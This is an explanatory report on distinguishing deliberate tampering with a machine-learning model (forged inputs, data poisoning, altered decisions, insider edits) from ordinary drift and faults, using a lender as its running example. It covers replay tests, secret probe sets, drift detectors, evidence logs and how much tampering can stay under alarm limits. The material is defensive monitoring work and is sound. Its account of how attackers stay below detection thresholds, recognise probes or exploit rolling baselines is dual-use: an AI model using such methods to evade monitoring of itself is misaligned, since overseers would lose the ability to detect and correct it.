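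Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe attacks by their target instead of their speed. They consider a classifier that separates legitimate cases from malicious ones, such as a spam filter, and an attacker who sends it test inputs to learn how to get past it. They give three characteristics that distinguish the resulting drift from other drift:

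- Only the malicious cases change.
- The change depends on the model in use, because the attacker has studied that model.
- The change is aimed at defeating the model, so it matters only if the model's performance falls.

At the lender, forged payslips would fit this description. Applicants who are bad risks start to look like good ones, while honest applicants look the same as before. The forgers also fake income because the model relies on it. If the lender switched to a model that relied on rent payments, the forgers would fake rent records instead. A recession, by contrast, affects people's incomes whichever model the lender uses.

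The researchers built a detector on this idea, called Predict-Detect. It ranks the input features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to two groups. A prediction model is trained on one group and produces the answers users see. A detection model is trained on the other group and stays hidden. However many test inputs attackers send, they can't learn from the answers how the hidden model uses its features. Their attacks therefore tend to evade the first model but only partly evade the second, so the two models disagree more often than usual.

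Suppose the lender's two models normally disagree on 8% of applications, or 400 a day, with a binomial standard deviation of about 19. If 150 applicants whom both models would have rejected forge their payslips, and only the prediction model accepts them, disagreements rise to 550. That is 7.8 standard deviations above normal, compared with 4.6 for the rise in approvals. With 25 forgers, the figures are 1.3 and 0.77, so comparing decisions with the hidden model's helps but would still miss the forgers on most days.

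When Predict-Detect raises an alarm, a person labels some of the suspicious cases, and the system confirms the drift only if the prediction model's performance has fallen significantly. Sethi and Kantardzic report that, in tests with simulated attacks, the system needed labels for fewer than 6% of cases on average and detected attacks that conventional methods with limited labels missed. The lender would find this labeling difficult, because it learns who repays only after months.

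Genuine drift can also make the two models disagree about honest applicants, for example when the lender expands into a region where people with good incomes have short rental histories. Honest applicants who pay off a credit card to raise their score are responding to the model, as an attacker would. Both models receive only applications, so they cannot detect the bribed employee who edits decisions afterwards.

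### A detector that resists poisoned data

Korycki and Krawczyk study attacks on a model that keeps learning from new data. An attacker can feed the model false records during a stable period so that it adapts to a change that never happened, or wait for a genuine change and send records that contradict it, so that the model adapts slowly or not at all. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that ordinary drift detectors cannot recognise these fakes because they measure how far new data differ from old data without examining what the new records contain.

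They distinguish two kinds of poisoning. In the first, the attacker adds individual false records, such as real cases with the wrong label. In the second, the false records form a consistent pattern that looks like a new kind of customer. An outlier filter may remove some of the individual records but is likely to miss the pattern.

Their detector uses a small neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns to compress cases and rebuild them.

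1. The network receives a case with features xᵢ and labels yₖ, and rebuilds them as x̃ᵢ and ỹₖ.
2. The detector computes the reconstruction error, R = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²], which is large when the case differs from what the network has learned.
3. It averages R over a batch of 25 to 100 cases and calculates whether the average is rising or falling over recent batches.
4. It tests whether the trend up to one batch helps to predict the trend up to the next. If it does not, the detector reports drift.

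Two additions protect the network against false records. One limits how much extreme cases affect what the network learns. The other uses a model of random noise to switch off inputs that seem corrupt.

The researchers tested the detector on 12 streams of between one million and 9.6 million cases. Six were artificial, with sudden, gradual or incremental drift built in. The other six contained real data from areas such as particle physics, laboratory sensors and network security. Because no real benchmark of poisoned streams existed, the researchers added the attacks themselves. They either gave 5% to 25% of cases a random wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 artificial patterns of 250 cases each. They compared the detector with five existing ones and used the same kind of classifier with all six detectors.

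The new detector had the best robustness score on every stream. With wrong labels, it averaged 0.82 across the streams, against 0.66 for WSTD, the best-ranked of the older detectors. With artificial patterns, the averages were 0.75 and 0.46. It also ranked first when only 5% to 30% of the cases had labels. Limiting the influence of extreme cases helped more against wrong labels, and switching off corrupt inputs helped more against artificial patterns.

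The size of these gains is hard to interpret because the researchers define the score as the share of performance that an attack destroys, which would make low scores better, but treat high scores as better throughout. Their accuracy results also favour the new detector, so the ranking is probably right. More surprisingly, with enough artificial patterns, the classifiers paired with the older detectors did worse than random guessing. Even 100 patterns add up to only 25,000 cases, or 0.26% of the largest stream.

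The speed of the genuine drift did not clearly affect the new detector's score. Under attack with wrong labels, the detector scored between 0.72 and 0.90 on the artificial streams with sudden drift, and between 0.77 and 0.86 on those with slower drift. This comparison is weak because the streams also differed in other ways.

None of these tests measured whether the detector could recognise an attacker. It reports only whether drift has occurred, and the researchers judged it by how well the classifier continued to work. They emphasise that an attacker has malicious intent and a careless annotator does not, but their first attack consists of random wrong labels, which careless annotators could also produce, and the detector would treat both the same way. Like an outlier filter, it might also suppress the first records of an honest new group of customers. Kuppa and Le-Khac likewise claim that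 their detector resists drift that attackers cause. It creates a new class when enough unfamiliar cases accumulate, but a new class of network traffic could come from an attack or from new software.

### How much weight speed deserves

Bayes' rule shows how much the speed of a change should affect the lender's suspicion of tampering. Suppose lenders like this one see 1,000 real changes in their outputs, ten of them caused by tampering. Suppose also that 20% of drift is abrupt, as are 90% of legitimate changes, 80% of faults and 80% of tampering. These percentages are guesses, because nobody has published a representative count.

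| Cause | All changes | Abrupt | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine drift | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| Legitimate change | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Fault | 140 | 112 | 28 |
| Tampering | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 465 | 535 |

If drift and tampering were the only possible causes, an abrupt start would raise the probability of tampering from 1.6% to 6.3%. This is the comparison in the joint guidance, and the rule is useful for it. With all four causes included, an abrupt start raises the probability only from 1% to 1.7%. If attackers were more patient and only half of their changes were abrupt, the probability would rise only to 1.1%.

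A slow change lowers the probability of tampering from 1% to about 0.4%. This estimate depends on the guess that few attackers work slowly, and an attacker who knows the rule has a reason to work slowly. The lender should therefore not close an investigation just because a change was gradual.

The speed of a change is more useful for dating it than for identifying its cause. If approvals jump by 150 on a Tuesday, the lender can look up who edited the model, the cut-off or the payroll feed that day. For smaller changes, a CUSUM test gives a rough date, the day after its running total was last at zero. In the earlier five-day example, that gives day 2, although the employee started on day 1. The date can also mislead if two things happened at once or if somebody planted the cause long before the change appeared. When a change has no clear start, the lender has to rely more on tests that need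 no date, such as running logged applications through a trusted copy of the model.

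## Which further tests separate tampering from drift?

Suppose the lender's approvals rise from 1,500 a day to 1,625, or from 30% to 32.5%. The rise is 3.9 binomial standard deviations, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the total fits at least two very different causes. If groups A and B become equal in number, the approval rate is

0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.325

If the mix stays at 60% and 40% but somebody pushes group A's approval rate from 20% to about 24.2%, it is

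0.60 × 0.242 + 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.325

More days of data would make the 32.5% more precise without helping to choose between these causes. Counting by group does help:

| | Baseline | The groups become equal | Somebody raises group A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: approved / applied | 600 / 3,000 (20%) | 500 / 2,500 (20%) | 725 / 3,000 (24.2%) |
| Group B: approved / applied | 900 / 2,000 (45%) | 1,125 / 2,500 (45%) | 900 / 2,000 (45%) |
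| Total approved | 1,500 | 1,625 | 1,625 |

In the last column, group A has 125 more approvals than its baseline rate predicts, which is 5.7 standard deviations.

This comparison can fail if the lender did not record the feature that changed. Suppose 25% of group A's applicants come from a price-comparison website and have higher incomes than the rest, so the model approves 35% of them and 15% of the others. If the website's share grows to 46%, group A's approval rate rises to 24.2% without any tampering. A lender that doesn't record how applicants found it would see exactly the counts in the last column.

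A fault in the recorded features can also look like a change in the people they describe. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If the software fails to match some users with their listening records and fills in zeros, recorded activity also falls, but no more subscribers leave than before.

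The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, in two ways without knowing who had left. Importance weighting assumes the population has changed, and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes only the recorded values have changed, so it pairs new records with old ones and keeps the old outcomes.

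| What really changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The software failed to match records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Assuming the wrong cause was worse than assuming nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues recommend recording what happens in the data pipeline, such as whether each match succeeded. The lender could store a flag showing whether it found each applicant's payroll record. That would help it tell a fault from drift, but somebody who broke the feed on purpose would leave the same flags as an accidental fault.

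### Replay tests and probe sets

A replay test removes changes in the applicants as a possible explanation. It relies on a model that is frozen, meaning that its weights and settings stay the same, and deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. New applicants cannot change such a model's answer to an old application. The lender would run the test as follows:

1. Take the logged applications, exactly as the model received them.
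2. Run them through a trusted copy of the model, whose hash matches the release record, using the approved cut-off.
3. Compare the results with the logged scores and with the decisions that applicants actually received.

If 125 of the 5,000 decisions differ on replay, neither drift nor chance variation in who applies caused the differences. If an employee changes 25 rejections a day to approvals, the changes are almost invisible in the daily total, but a full replay finds all 25.

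A lender that cannot replay every decision can replay a random sample. If a share p of the decisions is wrong, a sample of n decisions includes at least one wrong decision with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding one, the lender needs to sample about 182 decisions if 125 a day are wrong, and about 919 if 25 a day are wrong.

Exact comparison requires the same computing conditions, because small differences in rounding can change a result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists conditions that normally stay fixed while a model is running: the hardware, the software versions, the weights and the way the work is divided between chips. The number of requests the computer processes together varies. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), one re-run is enough for an exact check if the model and device are fixed and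 the software gives identical results regardless of that number. Language models that answer differently each time need a statistical comparison instead.

A probe set is a fixed set of inputs that the lender sends to the live model repeatedly. It needs no customer logs, and it also works when the model runs on somebody else's computers. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, studied how to choose the inputs, which they call markers. If tampering changes the answer to each marker independently with probability p, the number of markers needed to detect it with probability c is

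s > log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

Seven marker inputs are enough for a 99% chance of detecting tampering if each has a 50% chance of revealing it, but 459 are needed if each has a 1% chance. Ordinary inputs often have a low chance of revealing tampering, because an attacker usually wants the model to keep working normally. In tests on models that read handwritten digits, ordinary test images changed class less than 2% of the time after modifications such as compressing or retraining the model.

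Other inputs were more sensitive. The researchers altered images slightly to place them near the boundary between two classes, and up to 86% of these changed class after one kind of tampering. They also tried images made of random black and white pixels. Neither training nor an attacker's wish to preserve accuracy does much to constrain a model's answers to such images. After an attack that planted a hidden trigger, about 46% of the random images changed class, compared with 5% of ordinary ones. By the formula, using random images as markers reduces the number needed from 86 to eight.

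The lender's equivalent would be invented applications that score close to 600. If an intruder lowers the cut-off by ten points, every probe that scores between 590 and 599 changes from "reject" to "approve". The lender has to keep the probes secret, since an attacker who recognised them could answer them correctly and alter everything else.

Even good probes miss some changes. In one test, Le Merrer and Trédan compressed a model so lightly that its accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points, and none of their markers changed. At the lender, a model that approves anyone who names a certain employer would pass unless a probe named that employer.

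Le Merrer and Trédan argue that false positives are impossible with a deterministic model, because its owner knows the right answer to every marker. This is true only if every unexpected change counts as tampering. A mismatch in a replay or a probe set also leaves other explanations:

| Cause | Replay of logged applications | Probe set |
|---|---|---|
| Group B grows | Match | Match |
| An intruder lowers the cut-off | Mismatch | Mismatch near the cut-off |
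| The committee lowers the cut-off, but nobody updates the trusted copy | Mismatch | Mismatch near the cut-off |
| A bug corrupts scores on one server | Mismatch for that server's cases | Mismatch if a probe reaches that server |
| Somebody alters applications between the log and the model | Mismatch | Match if the probes are left alone |
| The lender retrains the model on poisoned data | Mismatch if the trusted copy is older | Mismatch if the stored answers are older and the retraining changed them |
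| The employee edits decisions afterwards | Mismatch with the final decisions only | Match if the employee leaves the probes alone |
| Applicants forge payslips | Match | Match |
| The payroll feed counts bonuses twice | Match | Match if the probes bypass the feed |

A match therefore doesn't rule out tampering. Forged payslips and doubled bonuses are already in the log, so the trusted copy receives the same false incomes. If the lender copied the model after retraining it on poisoned data, the trusted copy is poisoned too. Retraining on clean data also causes mismatches with an older copy, so the lender would have to examine which answers changed and why.

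### Estimating a label shift

When the replay matches, the cause may be label shift, in which the share of applicants who would repay changes but good and bad risks each look the same in the data as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate that share before the true outcomes arrive. They imagine a pneumonia model that normally flags 0.1% of chest X-rays and suddenly flags 5% in January. They reason that since the model is fixed, its inputs must have changed. That inference depends on knowing that the model is fixed, so the lender should run the replay first.

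The method uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer to each true class. Under label shift these frequencies don't change, so

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) × q(y), summed over the true classes y

where ŷ is the model's answer, p(ŷ|y) comes from old cases with known outcomes, q(ŷ) is the rate of each answer now, and q(y) is the unknown share of each class now. In matrix form, this is μ = Cν, where μ lists the answer rates, C is the confusion matrix and ν lists the class shares. The solution is ν = C⁻¹μ.

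The lender's model approves 35% of applicants who would repay and 10% of the rest. If r is the share who would repay, then

0.325 = 0.35r + 0.10(1 − r), so r = 0.225/0.25 = 0.90

The rise to 32.5% would mean that 90% of applicants would now repay, up from 80%. Dividing by 0.25 multiplies the error by four, so a standard deviation of 0.65 points in the approval rate becomes 2.6 points in r. If the model approved good and bad risks equally often, the matrix would have no inverse and the method would fail. The method also requires every current class to appear in the old data.

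The result can rule out a label shift. An approval rate of 40% would require r = 1.2, which is impossible because it would mean that 120% of applicants repay. But any rate between 10% and 35% gives a possible value of r, even if the bribed employee produced that rate. The estimate of 90% is therefore not evidence that the applicants really improved.

Score bands allow a stricter test because they give more equations than unknowns. Suppose 30% of good risks score below 500, 35% score from 500 to 599, and 35% score 600 or more. For bad risks, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

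| Score | Baseline, with 80% good risks | Label shift to 90% good risks | 125 applicants just below 600 forge payslips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 36% | 33% | 36% |
| 500 to 599 | 34% | 34.5% | 31.5% |
| 600 or more | 30% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The last two columns have the same approval rate, but their middle bands differ by three points, or 150 applicants a day, which is about 4.5 standard deviations. A poor fit shows only that a label shift is not the whole explanation. A covariate shift, such as a new region with unusual incomes, could also cause a poor fit.

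### Separating covariate shift from concept drift with WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use conformal martingales to find out which part of the data has changed. An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm about any change in the applicants, even one that the model handles well. WATCH gives each old case a weight to allow for such changes:

weight of old case i ∝ g(xᵢ)/f(xᵢ)

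Here f is the old distribution of inputs and g is the new one. If group B grows from 40% to 50% of applicants, each old case from group B gets a weight of 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, and each one from group A gets 0.50/0.60 ≈ 0.83. WATCH estimates these ratios with a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones. The p-value of a new case is roughly the weighted share of cases whose prediction errors are at least as large as its own.

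A second martingale examines the inputs alone. When it detects a change, WATCH starts adjusting the weights. The two martingales together suggest a diagnosis:

| Martingale on inputs alone | Weighted martingale on prediction errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | Stays quiet | Mild covariate shift, which the weights have absorbed |
| Detects a change | Raises an alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adjust for |
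| Stays quiet | Raises an alarm | Concept drift |

In an experiment on medical spending data, the researchers introduced a harmless covariate shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. With harmful concept drift, WATCH needed 116 cases on average to detect the change, while a method that tracked the model's errors directly needed 537 at the same limit on false alarms.

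Oda got less favourable results from a reconstruction of WATCH. When adjusted to avoid false alarms, the reconstruction missed three of five changes in one type of stream. Two of five unchanged streams set off alarms at every threshold Oda tried. Oda was promoting a rival method, and the samples are small, but a buyer shouldn't assume that the diagnosis is always right.

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to diagnose drift, not tampering. If applicants who are unlikely to repay forge payslips, the repayment rate at a given stated income falls, and WATCH would classify this as concept drift. A recession could have the same effect. WATCH also needs repayment outcomes, which take months to arrive.

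The lender could avoid that delay by using the decisions applicants received instead of their repayments. A frozen model's rule for turning applications into decisions cannot drift, so an alarm about that rule would have the same possible causes as a replay mismatch. Prinster and colleagues did not test WATCH for this purpose. Used this way, WATCH would be less sensitive than a replay, but it might help a lender that has no trusted copy of the model.

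### Labelled samples

The lender can use a small sample of cases with verified facts to answer questions it can't answer from outputs alone. Naveed and colleagues point out that monitoring can reveal a changed distribution without showing whether the change is harmful. The lender can label a case by checking the application now or by waiting to see whether the customer repays.

Checking a random sample of applications can find forged inputs quickly. Suppose 125 of the day's 1,625 approvals (7.7%) rest on forged payslips. If the lender picks 58 approvals at random and telephones the employers, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least one forgery. It should compare the share of forgeries it finds with the usual rate, since a few applicants may always forge payslips.

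Cai's *Towards Trustworthy Application of Machine Learning* describes a tool that helps find which input field is wrong. It starts with a prediction already known to be false because of one contaminated field, such as a wrong income that is still within the permitted range. The tool ranks the fields by how suspicious they are, and on average it put the right one first in 91.4% of cases across ten datasets. It does not identify why the value is wrong, and the possible reasons Cai lists include equipment faults, human error and attacks.

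Repayment data take longer to collect but can separate explanations that predict the same approval rate. In the baseline, 100 of the 1,500 people approved each day would default, or 6.7%. If the share of good risks has really risen to 90%, 50 of 1,625 would default, or 3.1%. If the rise in approvals comes from 125 forgers instead, and half of them default, the rate would be about 10%. In a sample of 200 loans, the lender would expect about six defaults if the share of good risks has risen and 20 if the extra approvals are forgers.

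Waiting for labels delays the answer by at least as long as the labels take to arrive. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, detection of real concept drift came 2,300 cases after the change instead of 1,300. The lender receives 5,000 applications a day, so about 450,000 more would arrive during a three-month delay.

Where labels are expensive, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing separately for covariate shift, label shift and concept drift, then finding the affected subgroups and collecting labels there. The lender could reasonably start with the 125 replay mismatches or the new approvals in group A. It should also label some ordinary cases so that it can tell whether errors are unusually common in the suspicious group.

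*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) uses labels to sort alarms about a model's performance. It splits the change in a measure such as the F1 score into a part caused by changed class shares (label shift) and a part caused by concept drift. If the drift part makes up at least half of the change, the alarm is classed as concept drift. This method can suppress alarms about label shift, but it cannot detect concept drift that leaves the chosen measure unchanged. A fraud that helps some bad risks and harms a few good ones could be hard to see in a single average.

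All of these methods assume the labels are true. If the employee who sells approvals can also mark unpaid loans as repaid, the lender needs labels from another source, such as the bank's payment records.

### Change records and motives

A replay mismatch shows that something other than the applicants changed, and change records can show whether anyone approved the change. The lender would list every edit to the model, the cut-off, the data feeds and the stored decisions around the time the outputs changed. It would then look for an approval that matches each edit in both date and content, because an approval to lower the cut-off by two points does not cover a reduction of ten.

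An edit without an approval is suspicious but may be innocent, since an engineer who repairs a broken service at night may leave the paperwork until morning. Even an approved edit may be fraudulent if somebody stole a manager's password or misled the committee, so the lender should ask the person who supposedly approved it.

Attackers may alter the records too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which is about catching people who smuggle a model out of a data centre, notes that its checks fail if an attacker can delete or falsify the logs. It suggests keeping two ledgers, one recording every input and output and the other every version of the model. Each ledger is a Merkle tree, a structure in which a single hash depends on every record. If the lender stores that hash somewhere the attacker cannot reach, it can detect any later change to a record, but not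 a record that was false when it was entered.

The lender can also ask who gains from the altered outputs. This question is too broad for the daily total, because every extra approval benefits an applicant and perhaps a salesperson, but it is more useful for individual mismatches. Suppose 90 of the 125 mismatches came through a broker that normally supplies 2% of applications. If the mismatches were unrelated to the broker, the lender would expect about 2.5 from it, so the lender has a good reason to investigate that broker and the staff who handle its cases.

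Tampering tends to leave different patterns depending on the motive. Comiter and colleagues imagined an outside party that skips running the model to save money. Its errors should have little to do with who the applicants are, while someone selling approvals would turn rejections into approvals for paying customers.

Such patterns don't prove tampering. A fault in one broker's data feed would also concentrate the errors there, and the payroll bug turns rejections into approvals without benefiting anyone who caused it. An attacker who knew that the lender checked who benefited from the errors could add random ones to hide the pattern.

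### Combining the evidence

None of these findings settles the matter alone, but Bayes' rule can combine them. The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability if there was tampering divided by its probability if there was not. With independent findings,

odds after the tests = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2

The lender expects 0.9 real alarms a year and 197 false ones, so the odds of tampering start at 1 to 219. Suppose a replay mismatch follows 90% of alarms caused by tampering and 2% of other alarms, a ratio of 45. Suppose also that the lender finds an edit with no change record after 80% of alarms caused by tampering and 4% of others, a ratio of 20. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements. Together they give

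(1/219) × 45 × 20 ≈ 4.1

The odds are now about 4 to 1 in favour of tampering, a probability of about 80%. An abrupt start has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 under the earlier guesses about how quickly each cause acts.

The calculation is too confident if both findings often have the same innocent cause. An update that an engineer forgot to record produces a replay mismatch and also leaves an edit with no change record. Suppose that among false alarms with a replay mismatch, the share with an unrecorded edit is 40% instead of 4%. The second ratio should then be calculated only from cases that already have a mismatch:

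0.80/0.40 = 2, so the odds are (1/219) × 45 × 2 ≈ 0.41

The probability of tampering is now only about 29%. If the missing record added nothing to the mismatch, the probability would be about 17%. The lender should therefore prefer evidence from a different source, such as phone calls to the applicants whose decisions changed.

The starting odds matter just as much. If tampering happened once every ten years instead of once a year, the two independent findings would give odds of 0.41 to 1, the same as in the example with dependent findings. If a single case of tampering lasted 20 days and caused 18 real alarms a year, the same two findings would give odds of about 82 to 1.

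A replay match is also evidence. With the same percentages, its ratio is 0.10/0.98 ≈ 0.10, which lowers the odds of tampering from 1 in 219 to about 1 in 2,150. But a match should not make the lender less suspicious of forged payslips, because a replay matches whether or not the payslips are real, so it is safer to calculate separate odds for each kind of tampering.

### Responding before the cause is known

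The lender cannot always wait for a clear answer, because it may be lending to the wrong people. It can hold the 125 mismatched approvals while it investigates and let the others proceed. If there are too many to hold, it can switch to a fallback, such as the trusted copy, a simple scorecard or human review. The trusted copy is a sensible choice after a replay mismatch, but if the payslips are forged, it would approve the same people. In that case, the lender should hold the doubtful applications and check their documents.

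The lender should preserve evidence before it repairs anything. After an attack like Eclypsium's on the weights in memory, restarting the machine might erase both the altered weights and the evidence of tampering. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the EU's AI Act requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that might affect later evaluation of the causes.

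Much of the evidence exists only if someone stored it beforehand. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends keeping at least the prompts, outputs, calls to other tools, searches that supplied information to the model, and each user's identity. It warns that without these records, nobody can establish what happened, when it began or how far it spread. In *Defending AI Systems*, the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, also recommends recording changes to an AI system's stored memory. These logs contain personal data, so the lender has to restrict access to them.

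The lender should not retrain the model until it knows the cause. The usual advice for concept drift is to retrain, and forged payslips look like concept drift. A model retrained on loans with forged payslips might learn that people who state high incomes often default, and start rejecting honest applicants who do. If the bribed employee's approvals went into the training data as examples of good decisions, the new model might approve similar applicants even if they paid no bribe.

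Updating the baseline is risky for the same reason. Whenever Oda's method raises an alarm, it replaces its reference data with data from after the change. This is reasonable for genuine drift, but after tampering it would make 1,625 approvals the new baseline, as a rolling baseline would. The CUSUM test might then raise an alarm only when the employee stopped tampering. The lender should keep the old baseline and a copy of the old model even after deciding that a change was legitimate.

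Delaying retraining can reduce accuracy if the drift is real. In Oda's experiments, a model that never adapted had an accuracy of 60.4% after one kind of concept drift, compared with 86.2% for one that retrained after each alarm. After a pure covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. A lender that suspects concept drift can limit the loss of accuracy by training a candidate model on verified cases and keeping it out of service until the investigation ends.

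## How much tampering can pass unnoticed?

With good logs and a trusted copy of the model, a replay test can find even a handful of altered decisions. Someone who sees only the daily totals has to wait until the extra approvals stand out from chance variation, and the wait grows quickly as the daily change gets smaller.

Suppose somebody adds d wrongful approvals a day, and the lender adds up all approvals since that began. After n days, the excess averages nd. The standard deviation of the total is 32.4√n, because variances add. The excess reaches three standard deviations when

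nd = 3 × 32.4 × √n, so n = (97.2/d)² ≈ 9,450/d²

The time to detection is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the daily change. By the time the tampering is detected, it has caused nd ≈ 9,450/d wrongful approvals, so halving the daily change doubles the total.

| Wrongful approvals a day | Days to reach three standard deviations | Total by then | Days if daily totals vary more, as below | Total by then |
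|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 190 | 10 | 480 |
| 25 | 15 | 380 | 38 | 950 |
| 10 | 95 | 950 | 239 | 2,390 |
| 5 | 378 | 1,890 | 954 | 4,770 |

The last two columns use a standard deviation of 51.5 approvals a day, which is what the lender gets when similar applicants arrive in clumps. This multiplies every waiting time by (51.5/32.4)² ≈ 2.5. If the extra variation carries over from one day to the next, the wait is even longer, because averaging over more days removes less of that variation.

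Even these figures are optimistic. The lender would not know when to start counting, and on the day in the table the excess has only an even chance of being over the limit. Reaching a 90% chance takes about twice as long. The table also assumes that the lender knows its baseline exactly. If the lender estimated the baseline from 90 days of data, counting for longer would not reduce the error in that estimate, and a change of fewer than about 97.2/√90 ≈ 10 approvals a day would typically never exceed three standard deviations.

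Genuine drift sets a similar limit. Five extra approvals a day raise the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the rate would rise by the same amount if group B grew from 40% to 40.4% of applicants. Over 378 days, many things the lender doesn't record could change by that much.

### Evidence per day and the false-alarm rate

The inverse square comes from how much evidence each observation provides. Statisticians measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, the average evidence for a change from one new observation, measured in nats. For a bell-shaped total whose mean moves by μ standard deviations, D = μ²/2. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that the average delay is inversely proportional to D, so faint changes take a long time to detect.

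*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on finding the point at which a language model starts to make things up, explains the classical rule for how long detection takes. If false alarms should be γ observations apart on average, a detector needs about ln γ nats of evidence, which takes ln γ/D observations when each one provides D nats on average. The paper estimates 3.5 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), so with one false alarm every 100 tokens, one or two tokens would be enough. At the lender, 25 wrongful approvals a day give about 0.3 nats a day, and five give only 0.012.

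The classical rule becomes inaccurate when a change is so slight that a false alarm may come first. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, work out this case for CUSUM, assuming an adversary who knows γ. For a small constant shift in a bell-shaped quantity, their results give

average delay ≈ (e^(−c) + c − 1)/D, where c solves e^c − c − 1 = γD

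Suppose the lender accepts one false alarm a year and somehow tunes CUSUM to the right size of change. It would then take about 13 days to detect 25 wrongful approvals a day, and about 95 days to detect five a day, by which time there would have been 475. The 95-day wait is much shorter than 378 days because the limit is less strict. But an alarm after 95 days is hard to distinguish from the false one the lender expects every year. If the lender kept the version tuned to 25 a day, detecting five a day would take about 126 days on average.

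With this test, a constant change of any size would cause at most about 475 wrongful approvals before the average alarm. One wrongful approval a day would add up to about 255, which is less than the total at five a day, because chance variation sets off an alarm every year or so anyway. Such an alarm limits the harm only if the investigation then finds the tampering.

Ramtin and colleagues show that this worst-case total grows with the square root of γ. A lender that wanted only one false alarm every four years could face up to about 950 wrongful approvals. The lender can therefore trade false alarms against undetected harm but cannot eliminate both.

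### The greatest undetected harm

Developers usually report the share of known attacks that a detector catches. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) argue that this share is a poor measure of how well a detector works against an attacker who knows the detector and adapts to it. If such an attacker always stays below the alarm limit, the detection rate is zero for every detector, good or bad.

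They propose comparing two other quantities:

- the greatest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time
- the expected time between false alarms

For the same time between false alarms, a better detector allows less harm. The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate per test, because "one false alarm a week" already accounts for how many tests the operator runs.

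The lender can use this measure to compare its two tests. A daily limit of 97 approvals above the baseline produces a false alarm for too many approvals about once every two years. Over 30 days, the total excess could reach 30 × 97 = 2,910 without an alarm. A CUSUM with an allowance of 12.5 a day needs a limit of about 190 for the same false-alarm rate. Its running total can't pass 190 without an alarm, so the undetected excess over 30 days is at most 190 + 30 × 12.5 = 565. Both tests would easily catch an employee who added 150 approvals a day for a month, so a detection rate based on that attack wouldn't show this difference.

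Urbina and colleagues tested a detector on a room-sized experimental water treatment plant. The detector used a model of the plant to predict each sensor reading, then tested how far the actual reading differed. When the test accumulated these differences over time, it caught every attack in the first trials. The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew the detector's model and limits. When the detector used the same kind of linear model, this attacker could push the water's acidity past the point at which it damages pipes and filters in less than three minutes. With a more detailed nonlinear model, the attacker could still do this, but it took more than five minutes.

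In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make a tank overflow. Tests that judged each reading separately prevented an overflow only when their limits were very strict, which caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented one while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That average is rough because the researchers ran the plant without attacks for only eight hours, long enough for about three false alarms.

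Tests with memory also did better than the memoryless tests used in most earlier studies, both on data from a large working water utility and in simulations of a power grid. At the utility, predicting a signal from a closely related one reduced the possible harm further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them. In the grid simulations, models that used control commands as well as sensor readings allowed about a tenth as much deviation as models that used only readings.

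How the grid was controlled also mattered. One type of controller, which adds up past errors and corrects for them, brought the frequency back to its target of 60 hertz when an attacker manipulated the equipment that carries out commands. But the correction took time, and a brief deviation of more than half a hertz can damage generators. The controller also gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings.

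A lender that automatically adjusted its cut-off to keep approvals at 1,500 would similarly correct its total, but it would reject honest applicants to make room for the wrongful approvals. The measure is also limited because, as Urbina and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls all the sensors and equipment can cause any amount of harm while every reading matches the prediction.

### Moving baselines and blind spots

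The calculations so far assume a baseline that tampering cannot change, whereas a rolling baseline gradually follows the altered outputs.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied how much tampering can pass unnoticed by detectors that compare new data with the average of past data. They assumed an attacker who can add records but cannot alter existing ones. According to earlier work they cite, the number of records the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move if the detector uses all past data. They found that the number grows only in proportion to the distance if the detector uses a fixed number of recent records.

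The lender faces the same choice. One day with 25 extra approvals raises a 30-day average by 0.83 approvals but a 1,000-day average by only 0.025. The longer average also follows genuine drift much more slowly.

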